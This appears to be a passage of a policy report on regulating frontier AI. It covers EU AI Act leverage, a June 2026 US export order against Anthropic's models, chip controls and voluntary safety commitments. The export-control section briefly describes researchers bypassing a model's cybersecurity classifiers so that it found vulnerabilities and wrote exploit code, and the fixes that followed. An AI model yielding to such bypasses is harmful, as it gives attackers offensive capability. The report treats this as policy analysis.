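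Suppose a developer makes $3 billion a year in profit from European customers, and a new European rule requires a safeguard. Applying it everywhere would cost $200 million a year, including sales lost to customers who find it annoying. Building, testing and maintaining a separate European version would cost $500 million a year, so the developer would apply the safeguard everywhere. If the safeguard also made the model worse at programming, raising the cost of applying it everywhere to $1 billion a year, the developer would make a European version instead. It would leave Europe only if the cheaper option cost more than the $3 billion a year it makes there.

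### Bradford's conditions applied to frontier models

Bradford's theory has five conditions. A jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to regulate and the political will to write strict rules. Its rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere (inelasticity), and companies must find it impractical to make a separate product for that market (non-divisibility).

The EU has about 450 million people, so it easily meets the condition on size. But developers care about their profit from AI in Europe, which company accounts rarely show. Alphabet received about 29% of its 2024 revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but most of that came from advertising.

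The EU also has more capacity to regulate AI than other host markets, even though its AI Office is short of staff. Its political will is less certain. According to World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind*, the US commerce secretary linked tariff relief to changes in Europe's digital rules, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act after large technology companies objected. Public sources don't show how much of the delay was due to outside pressure and how much to difficulties in applying the law, according to the article. The delay concerned the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, but the duties for GPAI models took effect on schedule.

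Demand in the EU is mostly inelastic, meaning that customers and developers can't easily avoid the AI Act by relocating. Europeans will not move abroad to get a better chatbot, and a developer can't escape the Act by moving its headquarters, because the Act also covers foreign companies that sell in the EU. But a multinational bank could shift some of its AI work to New York if the best models were available only there.

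Most of the disagreement is about non-divisibility, or how hard it is for a company to treat the European market separately. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) describes a de facto effect, where companies choose to follow EU rules outside the EU, as particularly likely for large US companies with high-risk systems. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted only a limited Brussels effect, partly because some companies could separate their European operations from the rest. Both forecasts predate the final Act and its detailed rules for frontier models.

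### Whether compliance changes the model

Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argued in an April 2026 essay that companies can easily divide their AI compliance between markets. As Schwab and colleagues summarize his argument, he contrasts the AI Act with the GDPR. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that collect, process and store personal data, and then had no reason to keep weaker systems for other countries. Under the AI Act, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers and regulators fuller paperwork. A second set of documents adds little to the cost of building the model.

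M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group in Kenya, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in October 2025. Iradukunda argued that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model as a whole, not to the products companies build on it. Because customising a model for each market would be expensive, the Code would become the worldwide minimum for the companies that signed it.

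The two are closer than they seem, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. He accepts that European rules may eventually require changes to such a model, and could then shape practice elsewhere if the EU specifies them early enough. This leaves open how many of the current duties already require such changes.

| Duty or measure | What it requires | Can a developer confine it to Europe? |
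|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and model reports | Documents | Yes |
| Incident reports | Documents | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | A document | The duty is European, but anyone can read the summary |
| Copyright policy | Respecting authors' refusals when collecting training data | Only by training a second model |
| Model evaluation | Tests | It can limit who sees the results, but they describe the model sold everywhere |
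| Filtering dangerous material from training data | A different model | Only by training a second model |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | A different version of the model | Yes, at the cost of maintaining and testing two versions |
| Filters on requests and answers | Software around the model | Yes, fairly cheaply |
| Staged access | A release plan | Yes, by releasing later in Europe |
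| Protection of unreleased weights | Company security | No, because there is one set of weights to protect |

Christoph is right about the paperwork, because a developer can give the AI Office more detail than it gives anyone else without changing the model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the model reports delivered to the AI Office as basically system cards, the documents in which developers already describe their tests.

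Iradukunda's argument is persuasive for measures that must be taken before or during training, because few companies would pay to train a second frontier model on unfiltered data just for customers outside Europe. The Act's drafters relied on the same logic for copyright, writing in its recitals that a provider should respect European copyright rules wherever it trains the model.

But the Code leaves developers considerable choice. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories must bring systemic risks to an acceptable level before they proceed, and suitable measures can include filtering training data, making a model's reasoning visible or staging access. A developer could therefore choose measures that it can apply only to users in Europe, such as a filter outside the model that blocks questions about pathogens.

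The developer might still have good reasons to run the filter everywhere. Once it has built and tested the filter, using it more widely costs relatively little. The developer would also know the results of the European tests. If they showed that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer fixed the problem only for Europeans, it would struggle to defend that choice in an American court after an attack. These are reasons to expect some safety measures to spread, but that is a weaker claim than Iradukunda's claim that the Code sets a worldwide minimum.

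European paperwork could also spread without any change to the model. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a standard summary for evaluations. The summary would state which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they tried to draw out its abilities, which statistical tests they used and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the evaluation met its own standard without repeating it. If each regulator designs its own form instead, a developer may have to prepare five different packages.

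The summary would make it cheaper for a developer to satisfy several governments, but the developer would still run the tests itself or choose who ran them. A standard form would make weak tests easier to notice but would not improve them.

The timing of guidance affects both routes. Without clear guidance, companies build compliance systems around their own reading of the rules, and those systems become expensive to merge later. In September 2026, a month after enforcement began, the law firm Slaughter and May observed that many of the issues most important to providers of AI systems and models were still unclear. A developer can hardly plan its next training run around a requirement that the AI Office has not yet explained.

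### What developers have done so far

Delayed and withheld releases are the clearest evidence that companies treat Europe differently. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU. Bard launched there in July, after the Irish data-protection authority asked for more information and Google improved its privacy notices and user controls. OpenAI's video model Sora reached the EU more than two months after its American launch in December 2024. Sora was also delayed in Britain and Switzerland, so EU law alone can't explain the wait.

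Meta went further in September 2024. Its licence for Llama 3.2 did not allow people living in the EU or companies based there to use the versions that can process images, though they could still use the text-only versions. Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation, and at the time it was in a dispute over training models on Europeans' social media posts. Leaving this part of the market cost Meta little because it was giving the model away.

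These cases show that a developer can vary the release date or licence terms between markets even when it has only one model. They are weaker evidence about the AI Act's safety duties, which did not yet apply to any of these releases. Most of the known disputes concerned personal data, and a developer might react differently to a safety rule because it has its own reasons to prevent a catastrophe and fewer reasons to stop collecting data.

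A company can make some changes worldwide and others only in certain places, as OpenAI did in response to the Italian order of 2023. It gave users everywhere a setting that kept their conversations out of training, but it introduced its form for objecting to the use of personal data in training for Europeans and promised the age check for Italy. X also took a mixed approach in January 2026, after its Grok tool produced sexualised images of real people. It said it had stopped all users from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that it would block the generation of similar images only where they were illegal. Several governments had put pressure on X by then, so it is unclear whether the worldwide restriction was a response to the EU.

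If developers introduced a new safety measure worldwide soon after the Code required it, that would be better evidence of European influence. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the Code would push developers towards safer practices. But measuring that effect requires knowing what the companies would have done anyway. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a draft of the Code with measures that leading companies had already adopted voluntarily. Where the two overlap, a company taking the same precaution in every country is weak evidence of European influence. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the EU rules.

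Documents that developers publish about their models offer a little more evidence. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) collected more than five million records from Hugging Face, including model descriptions, discussions and changes to files. Just over 1,500, or about 0.03%, explicitly mentioned the AI Act. In the descriptions, developers mostly claimed compliance or assigned responsibility to whoever used the model next, and explained little about how they had complied. This suggests that the law has had little visible effect on the many people who share models there. It is much weaker evidence about the few companies at the frontier, which can change their practices without mentioning the Act on Hugging Face.

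### Leicht's case for governing deployment

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that middle powers, countries with some economic weight but no frontier developer, should leave frontier development alone. He thinks highly of the Code's safety chapter as a tool, but expects that if a European requirement became a real burden, developers would ask the US government for help and use their own economic weight to avoid it. He also doubts that the EU has gained enough beyond what SB 53 provides to justify the effort.

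Leicht's explanation is mostly political. A large market can influence foreign companies most easily when few politicians are paying attention, because officials can introduce a rule quietly and companies can build their systems around it before anyone objects. The GDPR benefited from this, but AI is now a matter of national strategy. Leicht expects that even a Democratic administration in Washington would not welcome European control over American developers.

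Leicht also objects that the attempt uses up a country's influence with the United States for the benefit of the whole world, and that it lets American opponents dismiss AI safety as a European project. He thinks middle powers should strengthen their defences against criminals who use AI and prepare for the loss of jobs and income to foreign AI companies. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) add that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

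Leicht accepts the usual legal argument that a government can set conditions for entering its market without claiming to regulate development abroad, but thinks the distinction makes little practical difference. If a developer must change how it builds a model to enter a vital market, and cannot feasibly build a separate model for that market, the entry condition regulates development.

Leicht agrees with Iradukunda that separate models are impractical and that a vital market can compel a developer to change. He disagrees that governments will be able to keep such a rule once Washington objects. His prediction is largely untested, because the Commission has so far asked for information but has not publicly ordered a developer to change a model. Much of the evidence from the GDPR does not settle the question either, because the EU adopted that law in calmer times.

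His alternative also leaves a gap. A country can and should protect its hospitals against AI-assisted hackers, whatever the EU does. But better defences work less well against a new pathogen, where stopping a model from helping to create one may be much easier than protecting everyone afterwards. For such risks, a modest chance of changing the model could justify a fair amount of diplomatic trouble.

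### What a developer would lose by leaving

The sales a developer would lose by leaving a market limit what that market can demand. These include some sales elsewhere, because a company with offices in Paris and Chicago may prefer a supplier that can serve both. If a developer left Europe and a competitor stayed, the competitor would gain its customers and might keep them. If every leading developer threatened to leave together, the Commission would be in a much weaker position.

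The threat of exclusion will also become less credible if European businesses come to depend on frontier models. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that access to frontier AI is the biggest lever middle powers have for keeping their economic and military strength. A government that needs a model to defend its computer networks will be reluctant to order the developer to withdraw it. According to Reed, Leicht has suggested that allied democracies build their own frontier models, which he estimates would cost about $500 billion over four years. That would give them an alternative, but it would do little to help a regulator that has to decide before those models are ready.

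Smaller markets have less revenue to withhold from a developer. Kenya could not make a developer spend $200 million on a safeguard if the developer earned only $20 million there. It could ask for an evaluation that the developer had already prepared for the EU, since the extra cost would be small. Schwab and colleagues also cite the argument that several sizeable economies could change developers' incentives by agreeing on requirements for systems entering their markets. This would work only if the group's combined sales were worth more to the developer than the cost of complying, and if no member accepted a private deal for early access.

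Whether a large market's rule changes the model sold everywhere depends as much on the kind of duty it imposes as on the size of the market. The rule is most likely to have this effect when it concerns something the developer does once, such as choosing training data, and the developer knows the rule before it starts. If the rule concerns a filter or a release date, the developer can comply in Europe without changing what it does elsewhere. A developer's home government can also forbid the sale, even if the developer wants to stay in the market.

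## Export controls and the powers of the developer's own government

The United States first used its export-control powers against a frontier model in June 2026. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, and within hours nobody in the world could use them. The department withdrew the order eighteen days later. No host market has had so wide an effect on a frontier model so quickly. But the department relied on laws that Congress wrote for goods and technology, and it published no criteria for using them this way.

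### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it for cyber defence. Anyone could use Fable 5, but classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) blocked potentially harmful cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), only the most skilled human experts are better than Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting software flaws.

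Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When the government learned of this, senior officials held several tense calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. One official later described export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei had declined officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026).

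The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company then needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, because an internet address can show only roughly where a customer is. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

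Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. He did not explain what had created the risk. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it.

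### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, attackers could still get whatever this bypass offered elsewhere, despite the order.

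Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and the government has published no evidence that the bypass was worse than Anthropic claimed. A better argument for the order is that one bypass made others more likely. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks most of a model's forbidden abilities at once.

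Officials may also have been worried about who had access to Mythos. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the order to fears that a group linked to China had already gained access to the model. A later Semafor report said the concern was about one of Anthropic's partners, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Neither claim has been publicly confirmed. If access to Mythos was the main concern, a list of approved customers would have addressed it, but a better safeguard on Fable would not.

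Many observers suspected that the export order was politically motivated. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, traces the dispute to February, when Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the export order. His denial may be true, but the department had published no standard for checking it.

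### What changed by 30 June

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). His letter did not mention Fable 5, so for the next four days the only version anyone could use was Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

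He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and the company passes these to an older model. Anthropic says government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

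*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases later ones. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed. It is unclear whether the promises, the classifier or the damage to American industry did most to persuade him.

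Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. He denied that a phone call had prompted it and said the government had assessed the risk itself, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

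### What counts as an export

US export law covers goods, software and technology. Sending any of these out of the country is an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, and is called a "deemed export". For example, if a company in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, that is legally an export to India. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign.

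The department usually controls items by adding them to a public list. It can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Lutnick's letter also invoked a part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

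The main legal dispute is whether someone who asks a model a question and reads the answer has received an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers what the government might be controlling. The model's weights are the best fit, since anyone who has them has the technology. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect some foreign employees and almost no customers. The government might instead be controlling particular answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use certain items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. However, Lutnick's letter named two models and did not specify any type of answer.

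Access to the running model is the hardest to call an export. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies still rely on this advice and that it remains on the department's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. Its passage suggests that the House did not think the department already had this power.

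The department could reply that access gradually gives away the technology, since a rival laboratory can distil a model by questioning it at length. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary customers but less so for a laboratory that sends millions of questions, though the department could have targeted only such bulk users.

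The scope of the order is also hard to justify. The rule on military intelligence that Lutnick cited applies to named countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but his order applied equally to a Canadian paralegal. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left the legal question unsettled and the department free to interpret its powers the same way again.

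### How the order fares on the five questions

The order named the models it covered, an approach that requires no compute threshold or definition of the frontier. But it left out every other model that could do the same thing, including Kimi K2.7, over which the department had no comparable power.

The order's licence requirement was a poor match for the risk because it was based on nationality and so did not cover American criminals. They could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to tell Americans from foreigners. The order stopped misuse of the model only because the company could not block only foreign users.

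The government had more information about the model than a foreign regulator normally would. Its researchers had tested Fable 5 before release under an agreement with Anthropic, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the launch. But the information that led to the order came from Amazon.

No host market has intervened as forcefully or as early as this order did. Anthropic objected publicly but complied the same evening, three days after release and before any known attack that used the bypass. The order also applied inside the company, where most laws on frontier models have little effect. But Rozenshtein notes that a ban on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers best able to fix the problem.

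So the home government passes most of these tests, but the order has other faults. On 18 June two House Democrats and two House Republicans wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) to ask what evidence he had, whether he had judged other models by the same standard, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide. A published rule would have settled all of these questions in advance.

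Customers received no warning, hearing or compensation. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, some businesses that had built the models into their daily work had to stop mid-task. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to trace every internal tool that might call the models automatically, because a foreign employee could be using a model without knowing it.

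The power also depends on whether the government wants to use it. A government that is friendly with a developer or worried about losing a race can leave a dangerous model alone, and nobody abroad can make it act. But the possibility of an order now influences companies. Under Trump's executive order of 2 June, companies can choose whether to share models with the government before release, but Kessler told Congress that they know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it had done so at the government's request.

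This is close to a licensing system, but without written conditions. Anthropic has said it supports a legal power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish the technical features that concern it, using an existing category for newly controlled items. Congress could also let the department act first, as quickly as it did in June, but require it to give reasons within days and have the order expire unless someone independent confirmed it.

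### Chip controls

Lutnick's letter worked because Anthropic is an American company with its staff and offices in the United States. To slow developers in China, the US government restricts the hardware they need. Since October 2022, it has required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. The Commerce Department later extended the requirement to other countries from which buyers might pass the chips on. The rules also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because it uses American technology to make them.

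A developer with fewer or slower chips has to train smaller models, take longer to train large ones or rent computing power abroad. It also has less capacity to run experiments and serve customers. But chip controls set no standard for the model itself. A Chinese developer that gets enough chips does not have to pass a US safety test, and one that gets too few may still build a dangerous model. The controls can only delay foreign developers, and they do not restrict models from American developers.

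American policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let eighteen close allies buy chips with few restrictions and capped sales to most other countries. It would also have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main requirements took effect. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

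The controls' effect on Chinese AI development is hard to measure because nobody knows what China's developers would have built without them. China's small share of the world's AI computing power is consistent with the controls having worked, though American companies have also spent far more. Yet the best Chinese models have stayed only months behind the American ones. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already weakened the controls. It recommends adding other measures, such as limits on access to running models.

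### Smuggling, rented chips and enforcement

A buyer in a third country can order chips lawfully and then send them to China. The best-known allegation concerns Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major customer of Nvidia. Lau and colleagues describe claims that it helped supply restricted chips to China. The New York Times reported in October 2026 that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. It also reported that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months on suspicion of smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure.

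On 23 November 2026 the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American items. Neither the listing nor the intelligence officials' reported conclusion is a court finding. The department can list a company because it sees a risk, without proving in court that the company smuggled anything.

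Chinese developers could also avoid the controls without smuggling, by renting time on restricted chips in data centres outside China. The department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November. The rule will be harder to enforce than a ban on shipments, because a customer can rent through a shell company and customs officers have no shipment to inspect.

Enforcement has been uneven. By July 2026 the department had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008 according to figures cited by S&P Global. Yet it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. More money would help it trace shipments but would not affect sales it had approved.

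Records that a House committee chairman released in November show that by 11 May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Even if a frontier training run took 100,000 of these chips, the approved total would be enough for eight runs at once. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since said that it halted H200 shipments to China. Still, given the number approved, the government's own licensing decisions could matter more than smuggling.

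Members of both parties want to use the annual defence bill to limit that discretion. At the start of December they were circulating language from several bills. One of these, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar companies from selling China the most advanced chips or letting Chinese customers use them remotely. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. House leaders of both parties supported adding some chip restrictions, but Congress had not agreed on a final text. Nvidia had meanwhile begun to require some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips.

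### What allied governments can do about their dependence

The order of 12 June made no exception for allies, and the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American. Woodward and Rogoyski recount the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Losing access can affect security as well as business. In July 2025 a Google AI agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and its developers repaired it before attackers could exploit it. A country without such tools would have to wait for others to find the flaws in its software.

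Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. He is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost the models too. But a European hospital that loses a model it depends on is in the same position whatever Washington intended.

Allies also got some benefit when American officials pressed Anthropic to strengthen Fable's safeguards, because the new classifier protected people in every country where the model was on sale. The European Commission might have needed months to obtain the same change. But allied governments cannot start the American process, set its terms or appeal against the result.

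Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, run models on domestic hardware, keep open-weight models in reserve and pool resources with their neighbours. The American government would have to sign any guarantee, because Anthropic cannot promise a customer that it will disobey its own government. Even a signed guarantee might not reassure everyone. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite having been allied with the United States for decades.

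Strict export controls also have a downside for the United States. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, warns that they encourage buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop competing suppliers. He cites night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption as earlier examples. For frontier models, the alternative supplier would most likely be Chinese. Reinsch thinks loose controls fail too, because the technology leaks to rivals, and he offers no formula for balancing the two.

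### China's power over its own developers

A country that turned to Chinese models would exchange one foreign government's control for another's. Beijing can already use its filing rules to delay a domestic launch. Compliance Week (2026) argues that Beijing could control frontier releases more closely by adding little to these rules. One addition would have to cover models that a company offers only abroad.

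China also has export controls. In 2020 it added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok's American business. It could restrict exports of model weights too, and Woodward and Rogoyski think it might if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Foreign users could keep running the open-weight models they already had, but they would not get later ones, and within a year or two the old copies might be too weak to defend a network against newer models.

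## Voluntary commitments and what companies did with them

A company's voluntary commitment can apply where the European Commission and the US Commerce Department have trouble enforcing their rules. If a developer promises to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, it runs the test once, before release, and the result affects what people can use in Nairobi, Lisbon and Chicago. The commitment can also cover training and internal deployment. No government has to prove jurisdiction, because the company is applying the rule to itself.

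National laws are hard to enforce against companies abroad. Voluntary commitments have a different gap, since they don't cover companies that never made them, even domestic ones. Companies that did make them can also usually revise or withdraw them.

Several pressures discourage a developer from breaking its voluntary commitments. A bank or hospital may avoid a supplier known for cutting corners, though customers can rarely tell whether a developer skipped a test. Employees often can tell, and skilled researchers are hard to replace if they leave. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that President Trump made a series of policy changes after a little-known Anthropic engineer resigned and warned about the dangers of developing AI.

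Competitors can strengthen a promise by matching it, or weaken it by winning customers while taking fewer precautions. Companies also make promises hoping to persuade legislators not to regulate them. That motive fades once a government makes clear that it doesn't plan to legislate.

### The commitments since 2023

| Commitment | Who made it | What they promised | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, from July 2023 | 16 companies | Test models before release, share information about risks, protect weights, publish reports | Nobody |
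| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies | Define intolerable risks, publish a safety framework, stop if they cannot keep risks below the limit | Nobody, though anyone can see whether a framework exists |
| Frontier safety frameworks, from 2023 | Individual developers | Whatever each developer writes | Mostly the developer |
| Agreements with the US and UK institutes | Leading developers, including five with the US institute | Give government testers access to models | The institutes, which cannot block a release |
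| US executive order, June 2026 | Developers that choose to take part | Share models with strong cyber capabilities before release | US agencies, using a classified standard |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Let outside evaluators work inside the company | The evaluators, on terms the company agrees to |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Six companies | Set up internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | An auditor the company hires, and its own board |

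Seven companies made the first set of commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then available, so it did not apply to products the first seven companies were already selling. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that nobody set up a way to monitor what the companies did.

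The Seoul commitments were more demanding. Each company agreed to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep them below that limit. But each company sets its own limit, and can set it so high that it never has to stop. Three of the twenty signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, are Chinese, which makes Seoul the only group commitment in the table with members from both the United States and China. By November 2025, eight signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published the frameworks they promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

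Agreements with government institutes give outsiders direct access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI made the first American agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the model itself could do.

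The American institute has since become a weaker check. In November, Associated Press reported that the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had asked the institute's staff to report informally to the White House. As long as the institute publishes nothing, a regulator or customer abroad can learn its results only if the US government or the developer shares them.

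### Sharing models before release

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a government review before release, but only for models with advanced cyber capabilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. A developer can give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

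The order does not authorise compulsory licensing. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it voluntary in form but stresses how much government machinery it creates. If Congress later made the review compulsory, the test and the procedure would already exist. Although the review is voluntary, refusing to take part may also carry risks, given the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic.

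The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed companies on 4 August. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to do well on them. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear, since a company that missed the briefing has to decide whether to join without seeing it.

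The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside government can catch its mistakes. The federation wants federally funded research centres to assess the standard, and it wants the criteria for becoming a trusted partner to be made public. These changes would help American companies most, but a foreign hospital or power company could at least find out whether it had any chance of early access.

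On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators and called for industry coordination on the pace of development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). These commitments could give outsiders a view of earlier stages of the companies' work.

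An evaluator inside a company could look at training runs and internal use, which a tester with only the finished model cannot. But the Associated Press notes that companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. The value of the pledge therefore depends on the contracts, especially whether evaluators can publish a damaging finding without permission and whether the company can dismiss them for it.

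### The White House accord and its first deadlines

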